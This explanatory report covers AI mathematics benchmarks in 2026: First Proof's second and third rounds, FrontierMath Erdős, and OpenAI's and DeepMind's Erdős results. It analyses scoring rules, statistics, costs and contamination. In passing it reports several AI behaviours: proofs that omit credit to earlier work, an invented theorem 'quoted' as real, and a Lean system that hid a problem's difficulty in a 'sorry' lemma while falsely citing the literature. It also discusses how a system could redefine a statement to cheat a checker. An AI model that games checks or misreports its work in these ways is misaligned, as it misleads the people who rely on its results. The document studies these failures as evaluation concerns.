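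One referee of the UCLA answer, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that the answer cited the older papers and not his. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human author who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. All three answers still passed with minor revisions, because the mathematics was correct and the missing citation was easy to add.

Solving this problem took more than retrieval, since nobody had published a proof of the statement. Momus tried retrieval, applying Schwartz's theorem directly to the distorted triangles, where the theorem doesn't hold, and the referees rejected its answer. The successful systems had to rework each step for the new rules, and for the second half ProofCouncil also built a six-triangle band that surprised the referees.

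Adapting a known proof is also a normal part of research. The human solution to Problem 10 adapts an argument about groups to von Neumann algebras. The argument comes from a 2024 paper by one of the solution's authors, so here too the systems had a published proof to follow. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro found workable strategies but did not prove the necessary technical steps, so having a published proof to adapt does not guarantee success.

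By Schwartz's standard, though, the systems took the easier route. They got the central idea, which had taken him about four years, from his paper, and did the part he expected of a good graduate student. Their answers count as autonomous solutions because no person helped after he posed the problem, but they are not evidence that the systems could have found the central idea. The proofs did not cite his paper, so a reader who saw only the proofs could easily have credited the systems with the idea.

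Problem 2 was not the only such case. On Problem 1, the referees criticised the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro for not citing earlier work by Turetsky with very similar arguments. But on Problem 9, the three successful systems each found a different formula from the human authors and from one another. The round included both adapted and original arguments, and the score counts them equally.

### Why six out of ten is not a success rate

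The April screening favoured problems that current models could not solve. Suppose current models can solve 40 of every 100 ordinary lemmas, and a newer system solves those 40 and half of the other 60. The newer system would solve 70% of ordinary lemmas, but it would score 50% on a test drawn only from the lemmas that current models cannot solve.

The screening may have had little effect, since the organisers report dropping only two problems. Counting both as solved would raise ProofCouncil's score from six out of ten to eight out of twelve, or 67%. But the organisers had asked for problems that needed an unusual insight, and authors who knew what the models could do probably held back their easier ones, which nobody counted.

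Other choices made the test easier than ordinary research. Every problem had a fairly short proof, and the contributors had reworded some problems to help the models. We can't say whether these advantages outweighed the selection against easy problems. Even if the ten problems had been a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

The screening also gave the other three systems an advantage over Momus that was unrelated to the quality of the harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Momus, was one of the screening models, so it had already failed every problem in the test. GPT-5.5 Pro was not used in the screening, although versions of the related GPT-5.5 were.

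If anything, the selection of problems makes the improvement since February more striking. In February, when problems were not filtered this way, public models solved two out of ten. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro solved five, and the proofs could be longer. Easier problems are unlikely to explain the improvement, but its size is uncertain because the samples are small and the grading differed.

### Money from AI companies

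Unlike the first-round team, the second-round organisers asked for donations from AI companies whose systems they were considering testing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave money, though Anthropic did not enter a system, and a grant from Google.org was pending when the results came out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund also provided support, and the organisers sought foundation money to pay for testing non-commercial entries.

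The companies could not attach conditions to their donations. The money went towards creating the problems and assessing the answers, including modest research funding for the referees. The editors and the foundation's directors received none of this money. The foundation publishes full accounts of its spending.

These terms are much better than those in FrontierMath's original contract with OpenAI. First Proof's donors were public, and donating gave them no access to the solutions. Blind grading also made it hard for a referee to favour a donor, though three of the four entries used GPT-5.5 Pro, so a referee who preferred OpenAI's model could assume that any given entry probably used it.

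A possible conflict of interest remains, because the foundation will need money again for later rounds and companies may be less willing to pay for tests that embarrass them. Gilbert reports that the contributors discussed such conflicts at length, and she compares the situation to drug companies' sponsorship of clinical research.

There were other ties besides money. The ProofCouncil team had a research gift from Google and free use of Gemini. Terence Tao, who has cited First Proof as controlled evidence, was a principal investigator on the UCLA harness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that discusses the results, discloses that nine of its authors were developers or principal investigators of that harness. The organisers published the answers, referee reports and logs, so a mathematician with no such ties can regrade any of the 39 answers.

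## First Proof, third round: penalties for wrong proofs and a score of nine out of ten

In the second round, a false proof scored no worse than an admission of failure. In October 2026, First Proof's organisers held a third round with ten new problems and penalties for wrong proofs. ProofCouncil, the best system in June, passed nine of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which answered each problem in a single call without a harness, passed seven.

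Human proofs could now be up to twelve pages long, up from eight. From 2 to 5 October the organisers ran five systems, again with one shot per problem, 24 hours for each system and no human help. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each entry:

| System | Developer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models |
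| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an *open-weight model*, meaning its parameters are public and anyone can download and run it. First Proof had not tested one before.

### Three scores for each answer

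In June, Abouzaid and colleagues had used the referees' reports to give each answer one of four verdicts. In October, thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University and scored each anonymised answer separately for correctness, exposition (how clearly it is written) and attribution (whether it credits the earlier work it relies on).

The correctness scale runs from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a wrong proof can get a negative score, while a blank answer or one that admits to being only partial gets zero. An answer passes if its referees' correctness scores average at least 0.5, which allows for small errors that are easy to fix. Each answer had only two or three referees, so one referee could decide the result. With two referees, scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5, which passes, but scores of 1 and −1 average zero, which fails.

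Scoring attribution separately from correctness makes it easier to see cases like the one involving Möbius bands in June, when three systems passed by following Richard Schwartz's proof without properly crediting it. Under the October rules, such an answer could still pass on correctness but would lose marks for attribution.

### When a system should stay silent

Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system has probability p of being right. If it submits its proof, its expected score is

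p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A blank scores zero, so the system should submit only if p is greater than 1/2. Organisers could demand more confidence by raising the penalty. If a wrong proof scored −3, for example, the expected score would be p − 3(1 − p), and the system would need more than a 75% chance of being right. Intermediate scores reduce the confidence needed, because a flawed proof might still earn 0.3 instead of −1.

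Now suppose a system has an 80% chance on each of five problems and a 20% chance on each of the other five. The penalty gives it a reason to leave out the second group:

| | Submit all ten | Submit the likelier five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct proofs | 5 | 4 |
| Expected wrong proofs | 5 | 1 |
| Expected total score | 0 | 3 |

When the system submits no answer on five problems, it loses one correct proof on average, and the referees have four fewer wrong proofs to check. A mathematician who has to check every answer herself would probably accept that trade.

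However, a developer who cares only about the number of passes should still submit everything, because even a 1% chance of a pass is better than none. First Proof's announcement led with the number of problems solved, and most readers will remember that number. The penalty therefore discourages bluffing only if developers also care about the total score.

A system also needs to estimate its own chances fairly well, which is hard. In June, ProofCouncil's critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. In October, Siege was the only entry that didn't submit a proof for every problem, leaving out five. Three of its five submissions passed, which is consistent with submitting only when a proof is more likely right than wrong. But five submissions are too few to establish that it could judge its own work, and nobody graded the drafts it held back.

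### Ranking by passes and by total score

First Proof's announcement gives the number of passes and not the total scores, so the table below uses a simplified total, in which every pass earns 1 and every other submission −1:

| System | Passed | Submitted but did not pass | Not submitted | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
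| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean has more passes than Siege, but Siege has the higher simplified total because it submitted fewer failed proofs. The real scores are less extreme, since a failed proof can score anything below 0.5 and an admitted partial result scores zero. If passes earn 1 and failed submissions average x for both systems, MerLean's total is 4 + 6x and Siege's is 3 + 2x, so MerLean is ahead only if x is above −0.25. Their order therefore depends on how bad the failed proofs were, which a count of passes doesn't measure.

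The top two systems failed different problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives some of the individual scores, using short labels for the problems. Astra failed "flow entropy", "Tyurin mirrors" and "Darcy minimax", all of which ProofCouncil passed. No other official entry passed either of the first two. Astra scored 0.67 and passed on "geodesic boundaries", the only problem ProofCouncil failed. Every system except Humanize got full marks for correctness on "rhizomic topology" and "hyperfield cubes".

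### Correct proofs with poor writing and citations

Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's, so at least three of Astra's seven passing proofs and two of ProofCouncil's nine failed to credit earlier work properly. Poor citation can make a proof look more original than it is, as with the Möbius bands. First Proof still found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better than before.

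The writing was also uneven. ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on four answers, but about a third of its answers had a negative average. Since only one of its ten answers failed on correctness, at least two of the proofs that passed must have been poorly written. An expert needs a lot of time to check a proof that is hard to follow, even if it turns out to be correct.

### What the extra computing bought

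ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, so ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much for two more passes, or about $926 per additional pass. Since June, the cost of ProofCouncil had fallen by about 40% and the cost of OpenAI's entry by about 70%.

The comparison does not isolate the value of the harness, because ProofCouncil also used Astra Pro and models from two other companies, which may account for some of its advantage. As in June, the same money would also have bought dozens of runs of the model alone, though someone would have had to pick out the correct proofs.

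Choosing among answers would also be difficult with only these two entries. Between them, ProofCouncil and Astra passed all ten problems, but without referees, a mathematician with both sets of answers would not know which four answers to discard.

First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. A single Astra call costs about $3.60 per problem, which almost any mathematician with a research budget can afford. ProofCouncil averaged about $189 per problem, which is manageable for one important lemma but expensive for someone who wants to try dozens of ideas. Price alone didn't determine the results, since Humanize cost about $2,000 in total, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and passed none of the problems.

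### How much ten problems can show

Nine out of ten sounds like a 90% success rate, but a system with a lower rate could easily have a good day. To estimate the range of plausible rates, we can treat the ten problems as a random sample from a large collection of similar ones. The simplest textbook formula gives 71% to 109% for nine successes, which can't be right. The *Wilson interval* stays between 0% and 100%. If p is the share of n problems that a system passed, the 95% interval is

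(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For nine passes out of ten, this becomes (0.9 + 0.192 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or 60% to 98%. The other results have even wider ranges:

| System | Passed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| MerLean | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Siege | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Humanize | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

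The more conservative exact binomial method gives intervals of 55% to nearly 100% for ProofCouncil and 35% to 93% for Astra. With 90 passes on 100 problems, the Wilson interval would shrink to 83–94%, but the organisers would need ten times as many unpublished theorems and far more refereeing.

All these ranges are probably too narrow, because the problems, as in the earlier rounds, were not a random sample of research mathematics. We can't infer from them how a system would do on a problem that needs a hundred-page proof or has no solution.

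Two systems can have overlapping intervals without being equally good. Because ProofCouncil and Astra attempted the same problems, comparing them on the problems that only one of them passed is more informative. There were four such problems, of which ProofCouncil passed three and Astra one. If the two systems were equally good, each of these problems would be like a coin toss, and four tosses split 3–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, 10 times out of 16. The October results alone are therefore weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than Astra.

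Ten problems are enough to reveal a very large difference, though. ProofCouncil passed nine problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize passed none that ProofCouncil failed. Nine coin tosses all land the same way only 2 times in 512, or about 0.4%, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

Each system also ran only once. A second run of Astra might have solved a different set of problems, and neither the intervals nor the coin-toss calculation measures how much its score on these ten would vary from run to run.

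### Why the rounds should not be pooled

ProofCouncil's six passes in June and nine in October add up to 15 out of 20, or 75%. Combining the rounds gives a larger sample but mixes two different systems, because ProofCouncil relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June and had GPT-6 Astra in October. The 75% averages the old version and the new one, so it doesn't describe the success rate of either.

The problems and what counted as a pass also changed. In June ProofCouncil passed the problem about weighted coin tosses with a partial answer, but under the October rules an answer labeled as partial would have scored zero. The referees also rejected ProofCouncil's openly unfinished answer on maps between boxes in June, which the October rules would have treated more leniently, without a penalty.

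The penalties may also have changed which answers the systems submitted. A developer adapting a system to the October rules might make it abstain more often, and it would then get fewer passes than in June even if it were no worse at mathematics. Siege could have gained passes by submitting its other five answers, but it could also have received five penalties.

In a loose comparison of the rounds, OpenAI's entry passed two more problems than in June, and ProofCouncil passed two or three more, depending on how we count its interrupted June run. Even a gain of three could be luck. If 15 passes had fallen at random among 20 equally hard problems, the ten October problems would have received at least nine of them about 15% of the time. The case for real improvement is stronger than this calculation suggests, because OpenAI's newer model also did better on other tests, such as FrontierMath.

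### What the open-weight result establishes

Every answer that Humanize submitted contained major errors. The referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, so by this judgement it was at least half a year behind. In May, Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months across general AI benchmarks. First Proof concluded that the gap is substantially wider in research mathematics.

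The result is good evidence that this combination of model and harness was far behind the leaders, but weaker evidence about open-weight models as a group, or even about Kimi K3. The organisers did not run Kimi K3 inside ProofCouncil or Astra inside Humanize, so they could not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

MerLean used Astra and another recent OpenAI model but passed only four problems, while Astra alone passed seven. Some of that difference may be chance, but a harness can make a strong model perform worse, for example by leading it to drop a correct proof. Humanize may have had a similar effect on Kimi K3.

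Internet access is another possible reason. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search on. Siege and Humanize, the two entries with the fewest passes, ran without it. Search could have helped the other three find useful theorems and check their citations. Web access is unlikely to explain a difference of nine problems, but it makes the comparison less fair.

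The comparison with GPT-5.2 Pro also rests on the referees' judgement, because the organisers did not run that model in October. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini had together solved two of First Proof's ten questions, which had shorter proofs. Systems slightly weaker and much weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro might well both have scored zero in October, so the number of passes can't show how far behind a system is when the test is too hard for it.

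For that reason, First Proof's fourth round, planned for the first half of January 2027, will test open-weight and frontier systems separately to find out how the open-weight systems fail. A stronger open-weight model would be very useful for such tests. Organisers could run it on their own machines, so no AI company would see the problems beforehand. They could also keep a copy and repeat the test years later, which they can't do once a company withdraws a commercial model.

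### Running the test again after the answers are public

On 14 October First Proof published the problems, the human solutions, the systems' answers, the referee reports and the logs. Other researchers can now test their own systems on the same problems, but a system with internet access could look up the solutions.

The developers of Ansatz, the harness that had claimed passes on all ten June problems, tried to prevent this when they ran it on the October set. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes their precautions:

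- They copied the problem pages without the statements of the intended answers.
- They switched off web search and page fetching for every agent. An audit of the logs found no searches.
- They kept the published answers in separate grading sessions, which the agents working on the problems were not allowed to read.

The choice of model also helped, because Ansatz's workers used GPT-6 Astra, which the organisers had tested before the solutions came out. Unless OpenAI updated the model afterwards, it could not have learned the solutions in training. Later models could, and switching off the internet can't remove what a model has memorised. The June problems were already at greater risk when Ansatz attempted them in September, about three months after First Proof published the solutions.

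Ansatz's own AI verifier accepted solutions to nine October problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil had passed. The precautions make it unlikely that Ansatz copied the official solutions, and unlike ProofCouncil, it had no web search. But the verifier's grades are much weaker evidence than the referees' scores, because no expert has read the nine proofs.

A second language model compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers but did not review the proofs. This comparison can catch wrong conclusions but not bad arguments for correct ones, such as the public models' arguments on Weinberger's question in the first round.

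Ansatz's developers also counted a problem as solved if the proof relied on published theorems that it cited. With the internet off, neither the workers nor the verifier could look these up, so the verifier could have missed an invented theorem like the one GPT-5.5 Pro "quoted" in June.

The developers' own experiments show how much the choice of judge matters. When they ran one version of the harness on the June problems, the agents reviewed their own work and rejected only 3 of 831 claims. A fresh verifier then rechecked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The developers had chosen some of those 206 deliberately, so we can't treat 20 out of 206 as a general error rate. But the recheck removed one of the seven problems that this version had supposedly solved.

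Ansatz also had more generous time limits on the October problems. Its developers first ran it with a time cap, which left two problems unsolved. They then lifted the cap for those two and let it continue from its existing work, which produced one more solution. They acknowledge that lifting the cap was an intervention. Giving extra time only to failed problems can only raise a score, and First Proof didn't offer its entrants such an extension.

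Ansatz used about 83 million tokens over roughly nine hours on the remaining problem, "geodesic boundaries", without finding a proof that its verifier would accept. Astra, the model that Ansatz's workers used, had passed that problem in a single call during the official test.

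## FrontierMath Erdős: problems to which nobody has the answer

First Proof requires new unpublished theorems for every round. Test makers can avoid this by using problems that nobody has solved, but then they have no answer key and need another way to tell whether a system has succeeded.

Epoch AI has tried two approaches. One is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 problems that launched in July 2026, whose solutions are objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows very quickly.

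Each problem has its own checking program, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. If a problem asks for a matrix that doesn't exist, its program can never accept an answer. Most open questions don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. The programs can also be faulty, and Epoch removed two problems in July because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Epoch gives no percentage scores for this set because it retires each problem once somebody solves it.

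In September, Epoch and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, released FrontierMath Erdős. It requires proofs, which a computer checks.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A program called the *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. A referee might accept a proof that skips steps as obvious, but the kernel rejects it until those steps are filled in.

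Suppose somebody conjectures that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. In Lean the statement looks like this:

`theorem claim : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)`

The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so testing the first forty cases could suggest that the conjecture is true. It wouldn't prove it, because the conjecture covers every n. At n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so a system can settle the question by disproving the conjecture with this counterexample. FrontierMath Erdős accepts either a proof or a disproof, so a false conjecture is still a fair question.

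Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which marks a gap in a draft to be filled in later. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that misused it. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one lemma that nearly restated the theorem, then marked that lemma `sorry`. Telling it not to didn't help. It also left gaps for lemmas that it wrongly claimed were in the literature, much as GPT-5.5 Pro had quoted a theorem that did not exist. The `sorry` shows that such a proof is unfinished, even if a human reader misses the invented citation.

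A system could also cheat by changing the question, for example by redefining "prime" so that every number counts as prime. To prevent this, Epoch uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to match Epoch's copies, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and has Lean's kernel recheck the whole proof. It runs in a separate environment that the system being tested can't reach, and neither environment has internet access. Unlike BrowseComp, the benchmark has no answer key to decrypt. Bugs in Lean could still let a false proof through, but Epoch expects this to be very rare.

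### 68 problems and a budget of $300

Bloom's website listed 652 unsolved problems in August 2026. He had previously criticised using the site as a benchmark because its problems vary so much. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to known methods. For the new test he chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and a human solution to any of them had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

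The choice of problems reflects his tastes. Seven are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and one new idea might help with several of them. Three of the 68 items are versions of one question, whether the smallest number of colours needed for a certain colouring of the plane is 5, 6 or 7. A proof that the number is 5 would settle all three and add more than four percentage points to a system's score.

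Each system worked in the same published harness, with Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It could divide the work among copies of itself but got no human help. It had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

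Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money. These don't count towards the score, but they raised the number of solved problems to five:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
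| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeated attempts make the comparison between models more convincing, because two successes against none could easily be luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. None of the other four models solved either problem, and a model as good as Astra at these problems would probably have solved at least one.

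Repeated attempts also raised the cost per solved problem. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 56 of the other conjectures remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total.

### What GPT-6 Astra proved

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. One example is {1, 2, 4, 8}, which has 16 subsets, including the empty one. Its largest number is 8, which is half of 16. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has 16 different subset sums, but its largest number is only 7, or about 44% of 16. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed positive percentage of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reached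 about 22%. Astra proved that large enough sets can get below any positive percentage, but the proof doesn't establish how large they have to be.

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, posed in 1962, that a network with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every *tree* with k vertices, as long as n is at least k. A tree is a connected network with no loops. When k = 4, for instance, any network with more edges than vertices must contain both a chain of four vertices and a vertex joined to three others.

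Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. The quantity is the number of neighbours of the first vertex, summed over every ordering of the network's vertices. Suppose the network has n vertices and m edges. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and each edge gives a neighbour to two vertices, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.

The difficult step is to show that if the network does not contain a particular tree with k vertices, the same total is at most (k − 2)n!. The proof does this by induction. Combining the two counts gives

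2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". He thinks the proof for problem 571 is the most difficult of the five.

Astra solved problem 126 four times, using what appear to be three different arguments. Erdős and Paul Turán studied how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. For {1, 2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes dividing them are 2, 3 and 5. They proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the set, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. Astra's strongest result replaces the logarithm with a square root, so making the set a hundred times larger raises the guaranteed minimum number of primes tenfold.

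### Five defects in announced results

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test to address five defects in announced AI results. One is that failures go unreported, as in OpenAI's August announcement of ten solved problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, repeated an unconfirmed rumour that the company had tried about 500, which would make the success rate 2%. FrontierMath Erdős fixes its problems in advance, so readers know that the five models made 340 official attempts, two of which succeeded.

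Unknown costs are another defect. Epoch set a limit and published the cost of each solution, but the harness undercharged for Astra. OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Epoch later recalculated the costs and disallowed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Astra's budget tool had also shown about $140 left when the model had really spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct balance.

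Announcements also leave it unclear how much the human users helped. Epoch published its harness, and nobody guided the systems during an attempt.

The lack of a common comparison between models is easier to fix, but a shared harness may still suit one model better than another. The first five models also came from only two companies.

Contamination is the fifth defect, and the design only partly removes it. There is no complete proof for a system to copy, but most of the pieces may already be in print. Bloom notes that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. He expects it will take some time to work out how Astra's proof of problem 571 relates to earlier research. The Möbius-band proofs in First Proof raised the same question, but the author of the original argument was available to recognise it.

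Contamination will also get worse as solutions become public. Epoch AI counted 17 solved problems by 29 October, including Astra's five. Many of the 17 were solved at once in OpenAI's release earlier that month. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had training data from after June, so the solutions could not have affected their scores.

When Epoch tests future models, it can leave out the problems that somebody solved before the models' training data ended. If it left out all 17, the remaining 51 would be a harder set, because easier problems tend to be solved first. Astra's official score on those 51 is zero. A later model that scored 3% on them would have done better than Astra, which scored 3% on the full set.

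### 372 results and 353 formal statements

OpenAI's October release, which came from about 4,000 attempted problems, was much larger than any benchmark. It contained 722 papers written by an unreleased model, which the company sorted into 372 results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

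The number of attempts makes it possible to calculate a success rate, but the rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the percentages behind this table:

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A problem that OpenAI says it fully solved | 234 | 5.9% |
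| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. The average leaves out the thousands of problems on which the model made no progress. If every attempt had used three hours, each result would have taken about 32 hours. At least one important result did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI. It was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved a month later.

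Google DeepMind's search in May was smaller but easier to interpret. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems then in a public library. The agent spent at most 3,000 rounds on each statement and proved nine. They also tested a simpler agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean's error messages but had no specialised proof-finding system. It proved the same nine, but at a higher cost on the harder ones. They didn't test it on the 344 statements that the full agent had failed to prove, so this doesn't show that the two agents are equally good.

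The three projects disclose different things:

| | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI, October | DeepMind, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 68 conjectures, once by each model | About 4,000 problems | 353 statements |
| Solved | 2 by Astra, 0 by the others | 372 results, some of them partial | 9 statements |
| Prompts | Published with the harness | Published for ten results | Sample published with the agent's design |
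| Cost | At most $300 per official attempt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| Lean proofs | Required | 42% of results | Required |

DeepMind's result of 9 out of 353 (2.5%) is close to Astra's 3%, but the problems were very different. DeepMind took whatever volunteers had written in Lean, including separate parts of problems and easier variants. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems that DeepMind's nine proofs resolved unambiguously. Bloom's 68 problems are the hard ones, so there was a large improvement between May and September despite the similar percentages.

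We can't compare OpenAI's 9.3% in the same way, because the company used a different model on a different list of problems and counted partial results. Still, solving so many of Bloom's problems within weeks suggests that Epoch's 3% soon understated what the best unreleased model could do.

### Open problems against withheld solutions

Solving an open problem is better evidence of autonomous capability than solving one whose solution is withheld, because nobody had a solution that could have reached the system through a contract, a stored query or an old web page. If the problem was worth asking, mathematicians also get a new theorem.

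We learn much less from a failure. First Proof's contributors know how long their proofs are and roughly how many weeks they took to find, but nobody knows whether the proof of an open problem needs half a page or a new theory. The Erdős–Sós conjecture went unproved for more than 60 years and then turned out to have a short proof. Some of the 68 problems may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. When four models all score zero, we can't tell from the test which of them is best.

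The formal statement may also differ from what the mathematician meant. Problem 741, one of the Erdős problems in DeepMind's search, concerns the *density* of sets. A set's density is roughly the share of whole numbers it contains. For an irregular set, this share can keep rising and falling as the numbers get larger, so mathematicians must specify whether they mean its highest levels, its lowest levels or a single settled value. The agent disproved one part of the problem for the settled value and proved it for the highest levels, while the version for the lowest levels is still open. Lean could check both proofs, but it could not determine which version Erdős meant.

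Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from the same public library and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. At launch, Epoch warned that errors might remain and said it was looking for more reviewers. Long statements with many special definitions are harder to check than short ones. The formal statement of OpenAI's result toward the Riemann hypothesis is only nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

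Writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job in itself. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A system that had the correct 18-page proof and $300 to formalize it would probably have scored zero. Epoch had avoided Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems partly to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at writing formal proofs.

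FrontierMath Erdős also gives no partial credit. A system scores zero for proving most cases of a conjecture, or for showing that the conjecture would imply another famous open problem, even though mathematicians might accept that implication as a final answer to the conjecture.

For these reasons, 3% is a poor guide to how Astra would do on an ordinary research question. A month later, it passed seven of First Proof's ten problems, and it had already solved the last of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. Those results are more relevant to a mathematician who needs a five-page lemma, while Bloom's list is more relevant to whether AI can settle a question that specialists have failed to answer for decades.

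Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is readable or whether it credits the work it builds on. First Proof's referees scored both in October. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five proofs for his website. He describes these explanations as placeholders until human experts write proper papers.
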